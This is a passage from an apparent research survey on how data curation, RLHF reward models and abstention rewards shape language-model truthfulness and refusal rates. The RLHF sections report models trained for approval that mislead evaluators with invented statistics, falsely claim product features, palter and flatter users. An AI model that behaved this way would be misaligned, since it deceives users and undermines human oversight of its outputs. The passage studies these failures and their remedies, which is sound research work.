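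*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) extends the question to long answers, with three older models of about 7 billion parameters. The researchers compared Wikipedia text with biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions that the models had written themselves. They split each self-written text into single claims and filtered them. One filter kept claims that a checking program found to be supported by the relevant Wikipedia article. Another kept claims that a probe on the model's activations classified as true. A language model then joined the remaining claims into a training answer. If none remained, the example became a refusal.

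For biographies by Mistral 7B, one of the three models, the results were as follows.

| Fine-tuning text | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own answers, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own answers, claims Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own answers, claims the probe accepts | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

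The probe's selection contained more false claims than the Wikipedia-checked one, yet training on it gave more accurate results for all three models and all three kinds of text, by 0.1 to 8 points. The final grading used the same checker as the Wikipedia filter, which should, if anything, have favoured that filter. The probe's selection probably did better because, as Gekhman and colleagues proposed, unfamiliar truths teach a model to make claims it cannot support. Filtering the Wikipedia text itself with the probe also helped, raising the Mistral result to 66.9%.

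But much of the improvement comes from saying less. Keeping claims at random was almost as good as training on Wikipedia. Claims that only the probe accepted also tended to be shorter and less detailed, so the model may have learned to make safer statements. Multiplying the share of supported claims by the length gives roughly 19 supported claims per answer before fine-tuning and 8 after the best version. The fine-tuned model also declined to answer more than a quarter of the time.

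### What curators can do

**Filtering** is the obvious response to false text. Alber and colleagues screened medical statements in models' outputs against a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and caught 91.9% of harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a precision of 81.3%, so almost one in five flagged items was harmless. In a training corpus, however, false text may be so rare that even an accurate filter removes mostly good text. If a filter caught 92% of the million false tokens in Alber and colleagues' 100-billion-token corpus and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would remove 920,000 false tokens and about a billion sound ones.

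**Weighting sources** means sampling more text from reliable publishers and less from others. The curator has to do this because the model may not favour reliable sources on its own. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and this made no difference to the model's belief in the claims, although earlier research had suggested that models learn to rely more on documents that look reliable. Krestnikov's results on frequency suggest that changing the proportions would have an effect. Weighting also amplifies errors in the favoured sources and reduces coverage of subjects that appear only in minor ones.

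**Repeating true statements** targets individual facts. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) explain why a model may fail to learn rare facts even from an accurate corpus. If text about one brand's red shoes is a thousand times as common as text about another brand's blue ones, a model may learn that shoes are red. On PopQA, a test with many little-known subjects, further training on the facts raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a Chinese open model, from 16.3% to 38.5%, but lowered that of Llama 3 8B from 23.7% to 13.4%. Liu and colleagues then added training that made each model's most probable wrong answers less likely relative to the right one. Accuracy reached 48.6% for Qwen3 and 50.2% for Llama 3. This method requires a correct answer for every fact, so it is limited to facts that somebody has already catalogued. Liu and colleagues advise against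 changing the proportions of the corpus, because that can introduce new biases.

**Rewriting** keeps a document but corrects its claims. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tried this on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, corrected versions or unrelated text, then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. The copies trained on false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for corrected posts and 1 of 36 for unrelated text.

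A rewriter must correct misleading wording as well as wrong numbers. When Tian and Rizoiu used the accurate count of 24 but kept the misleading wording about arrests, models still asserted that police had arrested people for arson. The experiment covers one rumour, and the result for the false posts varied from 2 to 8 answers out of 12 between training runs. Rewriting also takes more work than filtering, since somebody has to establish the correct version of each claim. Rewriting before training is still better than correcting the model afterwards, which can restore its direct answers without restoring the decisions that depend on them.

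**Matching examples to the model's knowledge** is the method with the best evidence for fine-tuning. A curator can remove unknown facts, stop training early or finish with familiar material. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing unknown facts made almost no difference if training stopped early, so early stopping alone may be enough. Labels marking which facts are known apply to only one model, because the next base model will know different things. Matching also doesn't add knowledge. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* warns that if a model knows less about some groups of people, it may learn to decline questions about them more often.

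### Who decides what counts as false

Each of these studies relied on some authority to establish what was true. Krestnikov could check the mathematics with a program, and Tian and Rizoiu had a police statement. Alber and colleagues relied on a medical database, which cannot confirm a finding nobody has entered yet. The Wikipedia filter in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* treats a true claim as unsupported if the article omits it.

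Letting the model judge may not avoid the problem, because the probe in that study learned from the Wikipedia checker's labels. The probe could also inherit the model's errors. Slocum and colleagues found that an ordinary probe may classify a plausible falsehood as true if the model has absorbed it. The curator would then train the next version on that falsehood.

A strict filter would also remove text that nobody regards as an error, such as novels, which are full of false sentences. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that the risk is lowest for fantasy, where the events contradict basic knowledge, and higher for realistic stories about invented events in real places. Without any fiction, a model would learn much less about storytelling and the way people talk.

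Text about past errors is harder to filter. "Doctors once believed that bleeding cured fevers" is true, but a filter that splits text into single claims could extract "bleeding cured fevers" and reject it. A model that had never seen the arson rumour would also struggle to explain why the rumour was wrong. Developers can keep this material by rewriting it, preferably with each false claim and its negation in the same sentence.

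A curator who filters disputed claims by labelling each statement true or false has to take a side. The curator could instead include both positions in equal amounts. If each is internally consistent, Krestnikov's results suggest that training will favour neither. That is reasonable when experts disagree, but if the evidence has settled the question, it leaves the model as likely to repeat the false position as the true one.

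## Reward models learned from human judgments

Accurate training text does not help much if a later stage rewards the model for false answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can do this because its reward model learns from raters' comparisons, and raters may favour confidence or agreement over truth.

### From comparisons to a reward

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

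P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The predicted chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 point means 73%, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual training loss, which is equivalent to −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the comparisons.

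Suppose raters compare "It opened in 1871", which is false for our station, with "I don't know", and choose the false answer 70% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores the false answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher. At that gap it matches the raters' preferences perfectly, so more comparisons of the same kind would not remove the gap.

The language model now trains against these scores. The standard objective is the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the best possible solution, which in this notation is

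new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β).

With β = 0.5, the gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the false answer by exp(0.85/0.5), or about 5.4. If the starting model gave the false answer 20% of the time and otherwise said "I don't know", the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.36, which is a probability of about 58%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the probability would reach 99.9%, and the model would almost never abstain even though raters chose the abstention three times out of ten.

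Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, generate several answers and return the one with the highest score. This has a similar effect. When the same starting model generates four answers, at least one is false 59% of the time, and the reward model gives a false one the highest score.

Shapira and colleagues show that the size of the change also depends on how evenly the starting model's answers are split. With two kinds of answer, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability of the false one. If the starting model gave the false answer only 1% of the time, the same reward at β = 0.5 would raise this to about 5%. A biased reward therefore has less effect on a model that almost always gives the true answer at the start.

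A reward model can favour true answers on average even when raters prefer the false answer in most comparisons. If the model can fit the raters' choices exactly, the average reward gap (false minus true) equals the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over the pairs, where P is the chance that raters prefer the false answer. Suppose P is 60% in nine pairs out of ten and 1% in the tenth. The average is then negative, so true answers score higher on average. A few falsehoods that almost every rater recognises can outweigh many mild preferences for falsehood, at least when training changes the language model only slightly. Stronger training depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so a few very persuasive falsehoods can reverse the result.

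### Scores for confident answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how five reward models score expressions of doubt. They used four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer had a direct version and a hedged version, which began by saying the speaker was not entirely sure. A good reward model should rank the direct correct answer first, followed by the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer and the direct wrong answer.

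The reward models usually scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, when the hedged ones should have scored higher. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the hedged wrong answer won in only 2% to 38% of pairs, depending on the model. It won more often than it lost in only one of the 20 combinations of model and question set, where it won 63% of the time.

Fein and colleagues also found that hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a direct wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with a range of 9.4 to 30.6. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which then topped the RewardBench 2 ranking, chose the hedged correct answer over the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time on grade-school mathematics. A language model trained against this reward model would usually earn more reward for a confident mistake than for a hedged correct answer. The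 experiment did not include responses that decline to answer, so it supports the 70% in our example only indirectly.

RewardBench 2 tests whether reward models can recognise accurate answers. Its factuality section contains 475 prompts from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Some of the answers came from models that Malik and colleagues had instructed to make subtle errors. Random choice would score 25%. The leading models listed in the paper scored between 67.4% and 87.2%, so even the best model rated an inaccurate answer highest on about one prompt in eight.

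These scores may be too high. Malik and colleagues had two language models judge the accuracy of each answer and used only answers on which both agreed, which probably removed many difficult cases. A reward model with a good score may also still have other biases. The Skywork model scored 84.6% on factuality, but its accuracy in Fein and colleagues' test fell by 27.1 points when the correct answer was hedged.

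### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. Some of it comes from the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people comparing answers were more likely to prefer those that matched the user's views. According to Shapira and colleagues, this held even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may choose a supportive answer out of tact, or they may share the user's mistake.

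Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy by adding a user's suggested answer to the question. They counted only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The highest rate came from an older model, but a recent one from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%.

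For each question containing a false suggestion, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made a language model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Selecting answers with a reward model can therefore make a language model more likely to correct some mistakes and more likely to confirm others, which an average over all questions could hide.

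### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes people worse at judging answers. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. After RLHF, their approval rate was 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points higher, depending on the task and reward, while the models' correctness barely changed.

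The false-accept rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators marked as correct, rose with all three rewards:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward from judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward from general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

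The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations. Wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, and were harder to read.

The passage results are weaker evidence than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward model saw the question and the argument but not the passage. The language model saw only the beginning of the passage, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The language model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check whether its answers were correct.

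Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used general chat preferences, but with a newer language model that reasoned before answering. They also gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld part of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two experiments. They still think that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but their result suggests that the incentive is much weaker when the reward model has the evidence.

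A model can also learn to misreport facts it has been given. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, take their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for speech produced without regard for truth. They tested shopping assistants that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. Another model played the customer and rated the assistant immediately after the conversation. Training against these ratings changed how often Llama 3 8B said that a product had the feature the customer wanted:

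| What the table told the assistant | Said the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also compared the assistant's claims with the probabilities it gave when asked multiple-choice questions about the same features. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the two, so a value near 1 means that the claims hardly depend on what the model represents as true. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The probabilities only roughly measure what the model represents as true, but the increase suggests that training made the assistant less honest, not just more confused about the products.

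Paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, also became more common. The share of answers that did this rose by 57.8 percentage points in the shopping test. Paltering also harmed the customer's decisions more after training than before.

The experiment exaggerates the effect of ordinary training because it optimised a small model for immediate satisfaction in one kind of sale. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, paltering and three other kinds of misleading language each rose by about 8 to 10 points.

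### Users' ratings in ChatGPT

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case from a commercial product. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it also changed how the model used stored information about the user and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen stored memories make the problem worse in some cases. In its account, it describes no experiment that separates these causes.

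Users who rate ChatGPT's answers usually wrote the questions too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training a reward model on these users' ratings makes it favor sycophancy more than training it on independent ratings would, because people with a false belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. An independent rater may not hold the same belief. The GPT-4o case is consistent with this conjecture but does not test it.

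The trial before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred and how they used the model. A model trained partly on thumbs ratings could do well in this trial by pleasing users with false answers. OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress rather than to block releases.

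Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI reduced the problem by giving the model new standing instructions. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat hallucination and deception as reasons to stop a release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. These measures could catch another sycophantic model before release, but they do not remove the bias from the reward. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

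### Removing a bias from the reward model

Developers can try to remove a bias by changing the comparisons used for training, but this can create the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long answers. Developers of newer models had chosen training data to prevent this, but several of these models too often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The Allen Institute's model picked the correct answer 81% of the time when that answer was concise and 56% of the time when it was verbose.

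Fein and colleagues instead edited finished reward models. To find the direction for hedging, they collected the final-layer activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling the result to length 1 to get a direction p, they removed it from each activation h before the model computed a score:

h′ = h − (p·h)p.

This reduced the average penalty for hedging a correct answer from 22.6 points to roughly zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The edited models still distinguished useful from needless doubt. On MMLU, the Skywork model scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one in 65% of cases where it had ranked the answers correctly, but in only 34% of cases where it had not. Before the edit, it scored the direct version higher in almost every case.

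The same method reduced the length bias and some of the bias towards answers in particular positions. It worked less consistently for answers labelled with low, medium or high confidence. For one model, the edit raised the correlation between correctness and the confidence label that scored highest from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, the full edit lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength edit left it unchanged. Developers therefore need to test the edit on each reward model.

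Fein and colleagues could not fix sycophancy with this edit, because reducing agreement with users' mistakes also reduced agreement with correct suggestions or caused other problems. Users are often right, so agreement is often a sign of a good answer, and a single direction does not separate agreement with correct users from agreement with mistaken ones. They also found that removing one direction does not eliminate a weak preference for the writing styles of particular language models. The study did not train a language model against the edited rewards, so even for the biases that the edit did reduce, we don't know whether training would exploit some other flaw.

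Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. If the false answer in our example agreed with the user, the penalty would equal the learned gap of 0.85 points, and the model would still give the false answer 20% of the time. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. They did not test it in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several answers.

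Another repair is to estimate the reward model's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to do this, including measuring the disagreement among a group of reward models. Training can then give less reward where the models disagree. This helps when comparisons are scarce, but it cannot detect a preference that the raters share. If every reward model learns that raters favour the false year 70% of the time, the models will all agree on the wrong reward.

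### Better-informed raters

Instructions can change what raters reward. Suppose new instructions tell raters to prefer an abstention to a claim they cannot verify, and they now choose the false year over "I don't know" only 40% of the time. With β = 0.5, training would reduce how often the model gives the false answer from 20% to about 10%. But raters who cannot check the year would also mark down the correct one, so the model might learn to abstain on questions it could answer.

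Asking raters to be careful has limited value by itself. Wen and colleagues trained their evaluators on practice examples and paid them twice as much for a correct verdict on a passage question as for a wrong one. After the model's training, the evaluators made more mistakes than before, even though they still used the full three minutes on passage questions and spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on programs.

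Access to evidence seems to help more. In Chandna and colleagues' repeated experiment, access to the full passage greatly improved accuracy. They also used a program that marked quotations as verified only if they matched the passage word for word, which made invented quotations easy to spot. They did not measure this tool's effect separately, and it would not catch a genuine quotation taken out of context. When graders of factual answers are not given a passage, they also have to find reliable evidence, and they make errors.

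### Ratings after the outcome

Some misleading answers are easier to judge once the user has acted on them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees a simulated result before giving feedback. For example, a customer who asks for an 8K television first decides what to buy and then learns whether it has 8K resolution.

Hindsight simulation makes the rating depend less on the assistant's claims. With immediate ratings, an assistant can earn a higher score by making the customer too optimistic. In hindsight simulation, the model that generates the result is not given the conversation, so persuasive claims cannot change whether the television has 8K resolution. An inaccurate simulation can still add errors, but the assistant has no incentive to cause them.

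Liang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to simulate outcomes and provide the ratings. They then tested the resulting assistants with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. They scored how well each outcome served the customer, giving −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with the cheapest suitable product scoring highest.

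| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for both assistants, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the harm. Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On the hallucination part of the TrustLLM benchmark, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the version trained on hindsight ratings 0.50. Sycophancy fell only slightly, from 68.5% for the original model to 66.7%.

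Hindsight simulation suits decisions with a clear result that a simulator can predict. Liang and colleagues expect longer chains of events to need more adaptive simulations. Many factual questions have no useful outcome to simulate. For example, a person wrongly told that a station opened in 1871 may repeat the date for years without discovering the error.

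## Rewards for correct answers, abstention and stated confidence

The opening year of a station is usually on record, so a developer with the record can check the model's answer against it instead of relying on raters. This removes the bias towards answers that please people. The developer still has to decide how many points to give for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and this choice affects whether the model learns to guess.

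### What right-or-wrong rewards do to abstention

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often models still abstain after training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on unsolvable problems, such as ones missing a necessary number. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the unsolvable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models abstained on 1% or less after training.

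All the training problems originally had answers, so abstaining never earned a point. Shi and colleagues therefore replaced 10% of them with unsolvable versions, on which only abstaining earned the point. The table compares training with and without the unsolvable problems.

| Model | Abstains on unsolvable word problems | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on solvable problems (MATH-500) |
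|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

The smallest model did not learn to abstain until 30% of its training problems were unsolvable. Accuracy fell more on some other tests, by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. When unsolvable problems made up half the training set, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

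The factual results are less impressive than they look because the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all the aliens are, and every test of solvable questions was mathematical. A model that had learned to decline all factual questions would have scored 100% on the factual test. Shi and colleagues also used a language model to make the training problems unsolvable, and when they checked a sample by hand, about 13% of the changes had failed. Some of the training could therefore have rewarded the model for declining problems it could solve.

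Our station question differs from a problem with a missing number because it has an answer, which the model may not know. A model can spot a missing number without judging how reliable its own memory is.

### The answer threshold

A deduction for wrong answers makes abstention worthwhile without any special questions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

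p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero when

p > L/(1 + L).

This is the answer threshold, which is 0.5 for L = 1, 0.75 for L = 3 and 0.9 for L = 9. The 30% guess about our station scores better on average than abstaining only if L is below 3/7, or about 0.43.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) proposes setting L according to how serious errors are in a given field. It suggests L = 1 for homework help and L = 100 for medical diagnosis, where the model would have to be more than 99% sure before answering.

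Some developers instead fix the penalty at 1 and vary a, the reward for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 2p − 1 > a, so the threshold is (1 + a)/2. For example, a = 0.5 gives the same threshold as L = 3.

Both formulas describe the best response to the reward, assuming the grader's verdicts are correct. Training may not find this response.

### A guess and an abstention in the same group

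In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with the simplest version of this rule, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They used GRPO, which compares each answer with other answers to the same question.

When a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, a right-or-wrong reward gives both the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group. The three-valued reward gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1. The group's average is −0.5, so the abstention scores above average and training makes it more likely.

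The earlier group of sixteen answers about our station also comes out differently:

| Answer | Right-or-wrong reward minus average | Three-valued reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Right year (5 samples) | +0.69 | +1.31 |
| Wrong year (10 samples) | −0.31 | −0.69 |
| "I don't know" (1 sample) | −0.31 | +0.31 |

The right year still gains most, but training now also favours the abstention, and the fifteen guesses average slightly below zero. If ten guesses had been right and five wrong, the abstention would have scored 0.31 below the average. Abstention gains only when fewer than half of the guesses are right, which matches the 50% threshold for L = 1.

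Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, with and without retrieved documents to consult:

| Documents | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Right or wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
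| No | No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. With documents, the three-valued reward led to a correct-answer rate 7.8 points lower than the right-or-wrong reward did, and a wrong-answer rate 28.9 points lower. On hard CRAG questions that almost no method got right, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

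Abstention also seems to depend more on the question after training with the three-valued reward than after fine-tuning on examples of abstention. For comparison, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, relabelled the questions with no correct sample as "I don't know", and fine-tuned a model on the result. On grade-school mathematics, this model abstained on 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

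Larger models may benefit less. For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 51%.

### Tuning the reward for abstention

Wei and colleagues compared rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining on CRAG with documents. As the reward rose, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and correct answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. They conclude that 0 works best, but their main measure is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which equals the average reward when a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. A hospital more concerned about errors might prefer the model trained with 0.5.

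Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested four values of a on two small models, using multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The thresholds in the second column equal (1 + a)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
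| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences between the rows could be due to chance, but the change in Granite is far too large for that. Raising the abstention reward from −0.25 to 0.3 took Granite from answering almost every question to answering none, while Qwen3 still answered more than half.

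On open-ended mathematics problems, Jha and colleagues had the opposite difficulty. Granite abstained on only 0.03% of them before training, and on none after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives, so a model that never writes "I don't know" never receives the reward for it.

They then fine-tuned Granite before reinforcement learning, on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". The resulting model abstained on 39% of the problems. It got 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 66% right and 34% wrong for the model without this step, so it lost many more correct answers than it avoided wrong ones. (The abstention reward also differed between the two runs, at −0.5 and −0.25.)

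### When models stop answering

A rational test-taker with Granite's knowledge would still answer the questions it was most confident about. Che and colleagues explain how training can suppress even those answers.

With an error penalty of L = 4, the threshold for answering is 80%. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of them and a 20% chance on the other 60. Answering earns an average of 0.5 points on each of the 40 and loses an average of 3 on each of the 60, so the best policy is to answer the 40 and decline the rest. But a model that starts by answering everything loses an average of 1.6 points per question, so training reduces its general tendency to answer. If the model uses much the same internal signal to decide whether to answer any question, it stops answering the 40 as well as the 60.

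Developers usually rely on the Kullback–Leibler penalty to keep a model close to its starting point. In Che and colleagues' analysis, this penalty fails as the model stops answering, which is when it is most needed. If the model answers with probability s, a small change in its inclination to answer has an effect proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 50% and about 0.01 when s is 1%. The push from the reward and the pull of the penalty both include this factor, so both weaken as s falls towards 0. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.6 towards 0, so a developer watching the curve would see steady improvement.

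Che and colleagues prove that the collapse needs three conditions, at least in the simplified models they analyse. Answering everything must lose points on average, the questions must share a limited internal signal, and the model itself must choose whether to abstain during training. Their proofs do not fully cover ordinary language models, but they also trained real ones. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed and much later began to answer again, as the theory predicts.

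Jha and colleagues' results fit the first condition. Without the option to abstain, Granite had been right 46.8% of the time, above the two thresholds at which it kept answering and below the two at which it mostly stopped. Qwen3 had been right 67.5% of the time, above all four. But losing points on average does not always cause a collapse. Llama 3.1 8B was right on only 40.1% of the CRAG questions without documents, and after Wei and colleagues' training it still answered 55% of them.

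Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek's version of GRPO does, can also cancel the effect of L. In a group of fifteen abstentions and one wrong answer, a larger L moves the wrong answer further from the average but increases the standard deviation by the same factor. After the division, the wrong answer gets −√15, or about −3.9, whatever the value of L. A single right answer among fifteen abstentions would get +3.9. When answers are this rare, the model trains as if L were 1, so a developer who set L = 9 to get a threshold of 90% would get a threshold of 50%. Versions without the division keep the intended penalty.

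The grader can also cause a collapse into abstention. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on nearly all the CRAG questions, got 3.6% wrong and got essentially none right. A checker that rejects correct answers because of their wording makes answering less rewarding than it should be.

### Adjusting the reward to each question

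When the abstention reward is fixed, a model receives the same reward for "I don't know" whether its other attempts at the question were mostly right or mostly wrong. Several 2026 methods adjust the reward based on those attempts.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate p̂, the share of the group's attempts that were correct, leaving out abstentions. They add 1 − 2p̂ to the abstention's advantage, which is its reward after GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. In our station group, p̂ is 5/15, so the advantage of "I don't know" rises from about 0.34 to 0.67. If most attempts had been correct, the adjustment would be negative. The threshold remains 50%, but training pushes harder towards abstention on hard questions and away from it on easy ones.

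Pan and colleagues first tried putting 1 − 2p̂ directly into the reward. This raised the group average on hard questions, which made the rare correct answers stand out less, and accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the fixed reward. Adjusting only the abstention after computing the average avoids this.

The evidence that the method improves on the fixed reward is weak. On AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that includes false premises and missing context, the method had better abstention scores on 17 of 31 datasets and better accuracy on 11 of 24. Pan and colleagues trained each model once, for 20 steps. When they multiplied the adjustment by 0.3, accuracy on one dataset fell from 54% to 37%, although multipliers of 0.5 and 1 slightly raised it. This irregularity suggests that chance differences between runs may be larger than the improvement.

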